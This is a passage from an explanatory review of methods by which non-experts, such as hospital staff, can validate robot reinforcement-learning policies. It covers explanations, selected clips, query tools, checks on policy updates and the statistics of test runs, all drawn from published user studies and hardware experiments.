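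In a separate experiment, people had to build a house with the robot as quickly as possible. Novices benefited from explanations, but the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations than without, apparently because reading them took attention away from the task. A reviewer has more time before deployment than a player has during a game, so overload may matter less in validation. But the researchers had designed the robot's policy by hand as a pair of trees, each with only two levels of questions and four possible outcomes. The description was therefore exact, whereas a surrogate for a neural network would usually be larger and only approximate.

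### Working out why a robot failed

Some explanations show what would have had to be different for the robot to act as the user wanted. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generates them with a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. The user names the action the robot should have taken, and the world model predicts the situation that action would have led to. A second model, trained on the same recordings as the world model but in reverse order, works backwards from there to a situation in which the robot would have chosen that action. The user sees this situation as a picture. If a robot walks past the stove and the picture shows the stove against another wall, the user can infer that somebody has moved it.

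The researchers tested this with a simulated robot that made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Each of 70 people watched four videos in which the robot failed or worked inefficiently because somebody had changed the kitchen. All 70 saw snapshots from each video, and 37 also saw the generated pictures. They then had to choose, from 16 possible answers, which object was involved and what had happened to it.

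| What had changed | Right with generated pictures | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

These are large effects, and people with the pictures took no longer and found the work less demanding. The most interesting case for validation is the missing object that the robot didn't need. Its disappearance confused the robot, so the policy depended on something irrelevant. Even with the pictures, nearly three quarters of participants failed to identify this.

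Singh and colleagues deliberately made each robot brittle by training it in one unchanging kitchen. The participants knew that something had gone wrong and that the cause was in the kitchen. A stakeholder before deployment may not have seen any failure, and so may have no particular moment to ask about. The method also becomes less reliable in situations unlike those in the training data, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs to understand.

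People who saw the pictures reported more satisfaction and more trust. The survey refers to "the tool", which could mean the robot or the error reports. More trust in the error reports would be reasonable, but more trust in the robot would be worrying, because people had only seen it perform badly.

### Telling a safe policy from an unsafe one

Reward decomposition is an explanation that could reveal a bad policy before it fails. It splits the expected reward for an action into the parts that the designer added together. Suppose a vacuum can clean dirt at the very edge of a stair or turn back:

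| Action | Dirt | Risk of falling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the edge | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| Turn back | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The vacuum cleans the edge because 10 is more than 5. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000, the −20 means a 2 per cent chance of falling. An owner who sees this can object that the risk is far too high, which she could not tell from the total alone. But the table can contain only what the designer put into the reward, so if nothing in the reward concerns dog mess, the table will have no column for it.

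*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward decomposition doesn't suit robots whose developers handle safety separately from the reward. Its system trains two extra models that estimate future reward and future safety violations for each situation and action. It can do this for a finished policy without access to the network's internals. It then groups similar situations into the nodes of a graph, draws the robot's actions as arrows between them, and labels each node with its average reward and risk scores.

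The researchers compared the graphs with five simulated agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The graph correctly predicted the agent's action 63 per cent of the time for an ordinary agent and between 32 and 43 per cent of the time for the others, which were under attack or had added protection. The paper's introduction gives an error of less than 33.5 per cent for the risk scores, but its table of results shows errors between 33 and 63 per cent, and only one of the five agents had an error below 33.5 per cent. A reviewer who reads a low risk score on such a graph can't safely conclude that the risk is low.

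Shefin and colleagues tested these explanations on 270 people in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one kind of explanation and one of three methods for protecting the agent. Participants watched three videos of the agent succeeding under normal conditions, failing when an attacker forced it to take harmful actions, and succeeding under attack once protected. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also judged which of two agents, one protected and one not, was safer.

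| Explanation | Right answers about unprotected agents | Right answers about protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph alone | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with scores | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The last column averages the paper's results for the three protection methods. The paper seems to contain a misprint, because its separate figures for protected agents with the graph alone average 64.5 per cent, not 74.

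With every kind of explanation, people answered more questions correctly about the protected agents than about the unprotected ones, but reviewers most need to understand unsafe agents. The risk scores, which are xSRL's main addition to an existing type of graph, made no difference to the answers about unprotected agents and did not clearly help people choose the safer agent. In six of the nine groups, fewer than 60 per cent reported high confidence in their choice of the safer agent.

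Choosing the safer agent is the closest of these tasks to catching a bad policy, but it is much easier than validation. Participants knew they were comparing two agents, and they had seen one fail and the other succeed. A hospital usually has one policy to check and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so participants may have made some or all of the right choices from the videos alone.

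An earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they looked at counterfactual states, which are altered scenes used to explain the agent's choices. The study used a single planted flaw in a simple game, but the participants did have to find it.

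### Scoring explanations by repairs

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would measure whether an explanation helps somebody repair a broken agent, not what people think of the explanation. Their preliminary paper presents a design and some hypotheses but no results.

The researchers would plant a known fault in a simulated agent or its surroundings. For example, a temperature sensor in a data centre might read five degrees too high, or a cooling system trained on summer weather might have to work in winter. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, would receive the faulty agent and one explanation method. It could use the method as often as its budget allowed, change the code, retrain the agent and submit the result. The score would be

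repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_intact − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance on its task and the score can't go below 0 or above 1. If the intact agent scores 100, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 45/60, or 0.75. A coding agent that reached 76 without any explanation method would score 0.60, so the method would get credit for only 0.15. The researchers plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method. They would also test a coding agent that receives a plain description of the fault, to see how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault and how much in fixing it.

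One hypothesis is that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. For example, a chart might correctly show that a hospital robot slows down near the lift, and the staff might spend a week checking the lift when the fault is in a wheel sensor.

EvalXRL would avoid the problem of users who are satisfied but have learned nothing, and it would compare explanations with no explanation, which the xSRL experiment did not do. But a coding agent reads text and code very differently from how a nurse reads a chart. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking the results against interviews with about twelve people who know software engineering, which would make the benchmark more representative of developers but not of ward staff. The coding agent would also know from the start that something is broken, which a stakeholder has to discover.

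The score also depends on the task's reward or a similar measure, so a repaired vacuum that spreads dog mess through every room could still score 1.

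## What can people learn from watching selected behaviour?

A nurse who finds a decision tree hard to read can watch the robot instead, and she needs no training to object when it comes too close to a patient. She can't watch everything, so researchers choose a small set of clips or situations, called a policy summary, to show how the policy behaves. In experiments, good summaries have helped people pick the better of two policies and reject harmful updates. But some popular ways of choosing clips tend to leave out the faults that a reviewer most needs to see.

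### Why ordinary clips mislead

Most of what a robot does is routine, so random clips mostly show routine behaviour. A cleaning robot spends hours in empty corridors, and *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. If one clip in 500 contains a fault, five random clips have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and fifty have less than a 10 per cent chance.

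Watching from the beginning until time runs out can be worse. Amir and Amir compared three agents, programs that had learned to play a version of Pacman, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the weakest, although their average scores of 3,826 and 2,262 should have made them the easiest pair to tell apart. Participants' comments suggest that the best agent looked reckless because it took more risks early on. A buyer who watches only the first ten minutes of a demonstration could make the same mistake.

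### Ranking moments by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Amir and Amir propose, selects moments when the choice of action matters most. Like VIPER, it relies on Q(s, a), the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the best and the worst action. The table applies this rule, and two variants of it, to a cleaning robot with three actions. The numbers are made up.

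| Situation | Go on | Turn back | Stop | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 50 | 48 | 47 | 3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Patient steps out in front | −200 | 40 | 45 | 245 | 83.3 | 5 |
| Door of surgical ward, straight after an isolation room | 52 | 49 | 47 | 5 | 2.7 | 3 |

HIGHLIGHTS gives the patient scene a score of 245, far above the other two, so a one-clip summary would show how the robot reacts to the patient. In the Pacman experiments, the software ran 50 simulated games and kept the five moments with the highest scores. It showed each moment in a 40-step clip, because a single frame is hard to interpret without what came before and after.

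*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the variant in the last column, which subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. The patient scene then scores only 5, because turning back is nearly as good as stopping. This variant favours situations with only one good action. It also avoids a weakness that Amir and Amir acknowledge in their own formula. A robot with many possible actions nearly always has a terrible one available, such as driving into a wall, and this raises the score even when the robot would never take that action.

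The highest-scoring moments may all be similar, so a summary could show five patients stepping out and nothing else. A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old one only if the new one scores higher.

Amir and Amir tested the basic method, HIGHLIGHTS, on 40 people, who saw summaries of two Pacman agents at a time and earned a bonus for choosing the better player. The odds of a right choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would, for example, raise accuracy from 60 to 78 per cent. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which produces more varied summaries. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped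 most with the two weakest agents, whose scores were close. Many participants explained their choice by saying they had seen a ghost catch one of the two agents.

In the second experiment, people chose correctly much more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

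### Faults that the policy's own estimates hide

The nurse responsible for infection control would put the ward door at the top of the table, but all three rules rank it barely above an empty corridor. The robot's reward contains nothing about carrying infection between rooms, so its estimates treat going through the door as an ordinary move. A summary based on those estimates will probably leave the door out, and the nurse won't see the behaviour she would have rejected.

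Amir and Amir warn that weak agents may fail to identify situations that people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. This could help if one agent had learned badly, but not if all of them had learned from rewards that left out the same thing.

*Critical states*, a similar idea, have the same weakness. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines them in two ways. Under the value-based definition, a situation is critical if the best action is much better than the average one, as in the table's "best − average" column. Under the other definition, a situation is critical if the policy's entropy is low. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions. With three equally likely actions, it is 1.10. If the policy picks one action 98 per cent of the time and each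 of the others 1 per cent, it is 0.11, which is low enough to count as critical. The entropy definition works only if training encourages the policy to act randomly where the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, nearly every situation may look critical.

Huang and colleagues want people to see these situations before they accept a robot. A stakeholder could then reject the robot for taking a wrong action, for treating a harmless situation as critical, or for failing to treat a dangerous one as critical. The last fault is the hardest to spot because the only clue is a situation missing from the summary.

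The researchers tested whether people notice such clues in the video game Pong, with 72 participants divided among six conditions. Some saw a correct set of critical states. Others saw a set with one planted error, or were told only that the policy won 95 per cent of its games. People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less and were less willing to deploy it. People whose set lacked an important situation rated the policy about as highly as those who saw the correct set. They showed a slight tendency to take control from it later, but this was not statistically significant. With about twelve people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues also suggest that people assumed the policy could handle the missing case because Pong is so simple.

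A second study used two policies for steering a simulated car on a motorway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000, and the less trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations. Each of sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random situations from each, or a minute of driving by each. They then said whether they would take the wheel in new situations. Only those who had seen critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse policy. They also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but this difference was not significant.

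People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control from either policy. This could be dangerous, because one car crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640, although many of the crashes were unavoidable because the cars could steer but not brake. A summary can therefore help a buyer choose between two robots but leave her too confident in both.

### Clips that don't depend on those estimates

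A reviewer who already suspects a problem can ask for situations in which it occurs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, describe a method that searches for situations in which a robot behaves in a way the user specifies, such as moving very jerkily. It uses Bayesian sampling, which favours situations that are both likely to arise and likely to produce the behaviour:

P(situation | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | situation) × P(situation).

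The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the floor is wet 2 per cent of the time, and a cleaning robot brakes sharply in half of the wet situations but only 1 per cent of the dry ones. Multiplying how often each condition occurs by how often the robot brakes sharply in it gives 0.0100 for wet floors and 0.0098 for dry ones. About half of the situations in the sample will therefore have wet floors, even though wet floors are rare, and a reviewer would quickly see the connection between wet floors and sharp braking.

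This search can find behaviour that is harmless according to the policy's estimates, but somebody has to think of the behaviour and describe it in terms that software can measure. The nurse could ask for every trip from an isolation room to a surgical ward. Clips in which the robot upsets somebody would be much harder to specify this way.

*Counterfactual states* also do not use estimates of future reward. A counterfactual state is a scene changed as little as possible so that the policy chooses a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce these scenes for Atari games. One network compresses the game image into a code that leaves out whatever influences the agent's choice of action. Another rebuilds an image from this code and a list of action probabilities. If the list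 favours a different action, this network draws a scene in which the agent would be more likely to take that action.

Olson and colleagues developed the method so that end users could do acceptance testing, which makes it unusually relevant to validation. In their Space Invaders study, the generated scenes helped people discover that an agent couldn't see its own ship, and helped more than real game images in which the agent had chosen a different action.

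In this kind of test, the clue to a flaw is something that never changes. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) studied a Space Invaders agent with the same kind of flaw. In its examples, the altered scenes for this agent never moved the ship, while those for a normal agent sometimes did. People overlooked a missing scene in Pong, but they noticed that the ship never moved, perhaps because so much else in the pictures did change. People might notice in the same way that a hospital robot couldn't detect drip stands, if no altered scene ever added or removed one.

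A counterfactual state explains one decision at one moment, so somebody still has to choose which moment to examine. Olson and colleagues suggest combining their method with rules for selecting clips, but that would bring back the risk that nobody checks what the robot does at the ward door.

### Letting people question the policy

ASQ-IT, the query system by Amitai, Amir and Avni, lets users choose the clips themselves. The software first records a simulated driver many times and labels every frame with simple facts, such as the car's lane and whether it is behind another car. The user picks a start, an end and a constraint from menus, and the software returns up to four matching clips at a time. The menus for the driving task allow 30,000 queries.

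The researchers then built a faulty driver that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in artificial intelligence or machine learning tried to find this trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance. All of them first saw two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers, which they then tested with their system.

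Four of the eight ASQ-IT users ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The groups are too small for this difference to mean much. If the two systems were equally good, a difference at least this large in ASQ-IT's favour would still occur by chance about three times in ten.

How the two groups reached their answers is more informative. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the exact trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users, but three of the HIGHLIGHTS users later abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't request the clips that would have confirmed or refuted their guesses, and one complained that even 100 clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help to refute a guess. The clips also tended to show the moments just before a crash and didn't always include what had triggered the dangerous driving. An ASQ-IT user could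 request clips with cars in the same position in a different lane and check whether the driver still drove normally there.

A query can't find a trigger that never occurred during recording, and the cleaner can't ask about wet floors if an expert left them out of the menus. Participants also knew from the start that something was wrong, as in the experiment with the coffee-making robot. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using ASQ-IT for specific questions. This seems sensible, provided the nurse gets to ask about the ward door even if no clip prompted her to.

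### Teaching a policy with wrong examples

A course of clips can also teach people to predict a robot's behaviour. Narayan used demonstrations chosen to reveal the rewards behind a policy. Suppose each step costs a delivery robot 1 point. If one clip shows the robot taking two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, crossing the mud must cost at least 2 points. If another shows it crossing the mud to save four steps, crossing can cost at most 4. Together, the two clips narrow the cost to between 2 and 4 points, which ten clips of the robot on dry ground could not do.

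Narayan tested whether wrong examples improve such a course, as they sometimes do in mathematics lessons. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and took practice tests in new layouts. One group only predicted the robot's path. Another also explained its predictions in writing. The third group saw a path the robot would not take, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right path. Most of the wrong paths came from common mistakes in an earlier study. Participants took a final test straight away, and 30 took a second test one to two days later.

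The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Wrong examples did not significantly improve predictions on either test, and they did not make people feel they understood the robot better. The average number of right answers rose between the tests in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the other group, but chance could easily have produced these differences (p = 0.59). The abstract's suggestion that the technique improves retention is therefore stronger than the evidence. Only eight of the 13 people who had explained their own predictions returned for the second test, and those eight may have been the keenest. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

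Even a successful course of this kind would teach people only to predict what the robot will do. It treats the robot's policy as the right answer and corrects the person whenever the two disagree, so the nurse would have no chance to object to the robot's behaviour at the ward door.

### When an update makes the policy worse

Suppose the nurse complains that the robot keeps blocking the linen cupboard, and the supplier sends an updated policy. She has to decide whether the new policy is better. The natural demonstration would show the robot passing the cupboard properly, but the update may have changed its behaviour elsewhere.

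Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested which demonstration best supports this decision. Participants watched an agent on a small grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls and lava. They corrected its moves, and software then selected, from a set of policies trained in advance, the one that best matched the corrections. After each of five such updates, most participants compared the old and the new policy side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make things worse. The analysis covered 280 people in four groups:

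- **No demonstration.** Participants read that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically.
- **Same board.** They saw both policies on the board where they had given their corrections.
- **Random board.** They saw both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **Greatest contrast.** They saw both policies on a board where their scores differed most.

The researchers counted a choice as right if the person kept the policy with the higher average score over all 18 boards. When an update had made the policy worse, people who saw the board with the greatest contrast correctly rejected the update 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the same board. When the update had improved the policy, the contrast group did only slightly better.

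Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result with the same board to people's tendency to assume that updates are improvements. They cite earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. This would resemble people's affirmation bias with specifications. But the same board may also have misled people who looked carefully. The software had chosen each update to match corrections made on that board, so the update was more likely to do well there. In the group without a demonstration, 74 per cent of the updates raised the score on that board, but only 65 per cent raised the average. Some participants probably saw a real improvement and wrongly expected it to hold elsewhere.

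People who saw the same board were the best at judging that board. When an update improved the agent there, they recognised the improvement 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the contrast group. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed which demonstration left people accepting harmful updates.

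The reported p-values are probably too small, because the test must have treated several choices by the same person as separate observations. If each person counted once, the test statistic, Mann–Whitney's U, could not exceed 4,526 (73 people in the contrast group × 62 in the same-board group), but the paper reports 24,771 for the overall comparison. A gap of 31 percentage points is still hard to dismiss. The contrast board did better than a random board over all updates together, but for harmful updates the paper compares it only with the same board, so it doesn't show how much better the contrast board is than a random one in those cases.

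Choosing the board with the greatest contrast also requires a score that captures what people want. The researchers had one because they had defined the points themselves. A hospital's score might omit infection, which would leave the software no basis for selecting the ward door. The software could instead search for situations in which the two policies act most differently, whatever the score. Amir and Amir had already suggested this for comparing agents.

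A single contrast can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 6 points on one board and loses half a point on each of the other 17. The update is worse by 2.5 points overall, but the board with the greatest contrast shows a large improvement. A supplier should therefore show several situations, including the largest losses and the largest gains. Clips can't establish how often each policy fails, so someone has to count failures over test runs.

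### From games to physical robots

All the experiments above that measured people's judgement used games or simple simulations. Solomon and colleagues leave robotics to future work. Zhou and colleagues came closer by using RoCUS to analyse controllers for a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, but finding situations in which an arm moves jerkily is not the same as helping a stakeholder decide whether to accept its controller.

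The idea of showing rare and important moments should apply to any robot, because physical robots also spend most of their time on routine work. People will probably also struggle to notice what a summary of a robot's behaviour leaves out, and may struggle more in a hospital, where far more can be missing than in Pong.

The selection rules are harder to transfer. A policy trained by imitation doesn't estimate future reward, so engineers would have to train a separate model to do that before they could use HIGHLIGHTS. The number of possible actions also grows quickly with the number of joints. Huang and colleagues divided their car's steering into 200 settings to calculate critical states. An arm with seven joints and only ten settings for each has ten million combinations, at least one of which would be disastrous in almost any situation.

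Comparing an old and a new policy is also easier on a grid, where both can start from the same board. In a real corridor, the patient walks differently the second time. A simulator can repeat the scene exactly, but it may leave out the reflection on a wet floor that interferes with the real camera. Although nobody in these studies tried it, the hospital could ask the supplier to use simulation to find the situations where the two policies behave most differently. It could then stage the most worrying ones in an empty ward, with a member of staff pushing the drip stand.

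The viewers would also differ. Most participants were online workers who had just learned the rules of a game, whereas a nurse knows from experience which rooms and patients need special care. She may spot a dangerous route that they would miss, but only if someone shows it to her. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method demands a lot of the user, who must know the task well and infer from a few scenes what else the robot would treat as critical.

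## How many test runs are enough, and what do they show?

A tester estimates how often a policy fails by running it in chosen conditions and scoring each run as a success or a failure. Researchers often manage only 10 to 60 runs per policy, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, because somebody has to reset the scene after each run. Even if every run succeeds, the policy may fail more often than a hospital would accept.

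### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of all runs, and the result of one run has no influence on the next. The chance that n runs in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out every p that would produce n clean runs less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest failure rate that remains possible is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

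The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who always uses this rule will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means. The table assumes ten minutes per run, including the reset.

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 40 minutes |
| 25 | 11.3% | 4 hours |
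| 50 | 5.8% | 8 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 499 hours |

After fifty clean runs, a robot that delivers 40 trays a day could still fail more than twice a day. If its true failure rate were 2 per cent, it would have a 36 per cent chance of completing all fifty runs without a fault. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean runs, or twelve working weeks. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. One failure in 50 runs also raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent.

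The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. There were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. RAND estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the death rate per mile gives the same figure. Strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again whenever the developer changes the policy.

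### When the ward differs from the test

The limit holds only if the tester draws test situations from the same mix that the robot will meet in service. Snyder and colleagues state a version of this assumption, and one of their experiments shows how much a policy's success rate can change when the objects change. A two-armed robot cleaned up a spill in 80 per cent of 50 runs with a white towel and a short blue mug, which resembled its training scenes. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28 per cent of runs.

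A policy can start failing after a change too small for people to notice. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the researchers reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed all eight runs from the same positions. Four of those failures came from two positions where it had succeeded every time in the earlier runs.

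A new kitchen could have the same effect in a hospital. Suppose the supplier records 2,995 runs without a failure in its own kitchen. The hospital then sends one delivery in ten to a kitchen with a shiny steel counter, where the robot fails half the time. The supplier's calculation was correct, but it applied only to the supplier's kitchen. In the hospital, the robot will fail in at least 5 per cent of all deliveries, about fifty times the rate the test seemed to guarantee.

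The results can also depend on who operates the robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the people who record the demonstrations shouldn't also run the tests, because people who work closely with a robot know how to set it up to succeed. A supplier's engineer may unthinkingly put the tray where the camera sees it best, while a new cleaner will put it wherever there is room.

Repeating the same few situations makes a test look larger than it is. In one towel-folding test, Snyder and colleagues ran each policy ten times from each of five starting positions. This is a reasonable way to give two policies equal conditions, but a buyer may learn much less from these fifty runs than from runs in fifty different situations. In the shirt-folding tests, two policies always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If the starting position completely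 determined the result, fifty successful runs from five randomly chosen positions would provide only as much evidence as five independent runs, and up to 45 per cent of all starting positions could still lead to failure.

A hospital can reduce these problems by asking the nurse and the cleaner to list the situations that occur on the ward and roughly how often each one occurs. The tester can then draw from that list at random. The list won't cover situations that nobody thought of, but it will include the wet corner and the meal trolleys.

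### Is 45 out of 50 better than 40 out of 50?

Suppose the hospital tests its current policy and an update 50 times each. The update succeeds 45 times and the current policy 40 times. The update's success rate is ten percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse to 24 points better. If the two policies were equally good, chance alone would give one of them ten or more of the 15 total failures about 26 per cent of the time.

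The test therefore doesn't establish that the two policies differ. If their true success rates were 90 and 80 per cent, the hospital would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Snyder and colleagues had the same difficulty with two published policies, Octo and OpenVLA, which had to put a toy carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 runs and OpenVLA in 76, and none of the statistical tests they tried detected a difference. They estimate that a confident answer would require planning for about 500 runs per policy if the true rates matched these results.

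A hospital that has to choose today should still prefer the update if nothing else distinguishes the two policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrate a Bayesian analysis that estimates the probability that one policy is better than another. If we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, the update's 45 successes against the current policy's 40 leave about a 9 per cent chance that the current policy is better. That risk may be acceptable if both policies fail harmlessly, but not if the update's five failures were collisions and the current policy's ten were late deliveries.

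### Stopping a comparison early

If testers watch the results come in and stop once one policy is clearly ahead, an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms, because each look at the results is another chance to see a convincing lead that is only luck. When Snyder and colleagues simulated a tester who repeated a standard test after every run, the false alarm rate exceeded the intended limit of 5 per cent.

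Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. STEP, which Snyder and colleagues propose, handles runs scored as success or failure. The tester first sets a maximum number of runs, and the software spreads the permitted 5 per cent risk of a false alarm evenly over them. Before testing starts, it also calculates which pairs of success counts would differ enough to justify stopping at each stage. In the towel-folding test, an early version of a policy succeeded 56 per cent of the time and a later version 92 per cent. STEP needed between 19 and 23 runs of each to detect the improvement, depending on the maximum, instead of 50. Across their experiments, it needed up to 32 per cent fewer runs than earlier sequential methods.

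A later method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Binary Success*. It works like the account of a gambler who bets that the new policy is better. The account starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the software multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, which the software adjusts as results arrive. If the new policy is no better, the account doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the account reaches 20.

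For example, suppose the bet stays at 0.5, the new policy completes three quarters of the task in every run, and the old one completes a quarter. Each pair of runs multiplies the account by 1.25, so it passes 20 after 14 pairs. If the tester counted only complete deliveries, both policies would score 0 and the account would never change.

The researchers applied both methods to recorded results from five hardware tasks, with 50 runs per policy on each. N-SCORE with partial credit used 286 of the 500 runs, while STEP with only success or failure used 376. The reduction came mainly from the more detailed scores, since an older method that also used partial credit needed only 260. But partial credit can hide failures that matter to stakeholders. For example, a robot may score 75 per cent for collecting a tray, crossing the ward and finding the right bed, even if it then spills soup on the bed.

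A 5 per cent limit on false alarms means that the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of approving an update that is no better. The share of approved updates that are no better can still be much higher. Suppose ten of a supplier's next 100 updates are real improvements, and the test recognises eight of them. It may also approve four or five of the other 90, so about a third of the approved updates could be no improvement. The main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* is worded as if 95 per cent of approved updates would be improvements, but its proof only establishes the limit on false alarms.

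### What counts as a success

Two people can watch the same run and score it differently. Three researchers in Kress-Gazit's group once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated with the cup above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them considered the run a failure and the third a success. This anecdote doesn't show how often scorers disagree, but it does show that "pour the ice into the sink" was too vague a criterion.

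Some researchers recommend writing detailed criteria before the test, for example that the robot must pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it over. The person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, since a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities. When comparing policies, the tester should alternate between them in one session without knowing which is running.

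Lenient scoring makes clean runs weaker evidence. If the scorer recognises only 80 per cent of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 7.3 per cent after fifty apparently clean runs, instead of 5.8 per cent. A precise criterion can also leave out failures that matter. In a test where a robot had to put an energy bar on a tray, Kress-Gazit's group counted a run as successful if the bar ended up on the tray and the tray was on the table. They stated that collisions with other objects didn't count as failures, although a hospital would want them to count.

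A success rate doesn't show how a policy fails. In the energy-bar test, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14. The first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked the bar up every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. For a robot that delivers medicine, failing to pick up a box is a nuisance, while leaving it at the wrong bed could injure someone.

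The researchers therefore recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers for every run. One policy for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs. The rubric showed that the policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but failed to pick up the pancake afterwards in 18 runs. The researchers also suggest using software to calculate by how much each run satisfied a formula.

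Even a detailed score can miss differences that people notice. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators gave each of two policies a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. They regularly gave both the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. A patient might prefer the slower one, so it matters whose preference the test records.

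### Testing in many places

Distributed testing spreads the runs over many places, so the quirks of any one laboratory have less influence on the result. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two policies without revealing which they were, and the evaluator ran one after the other under conditions as similar as possible. Software combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven policies.

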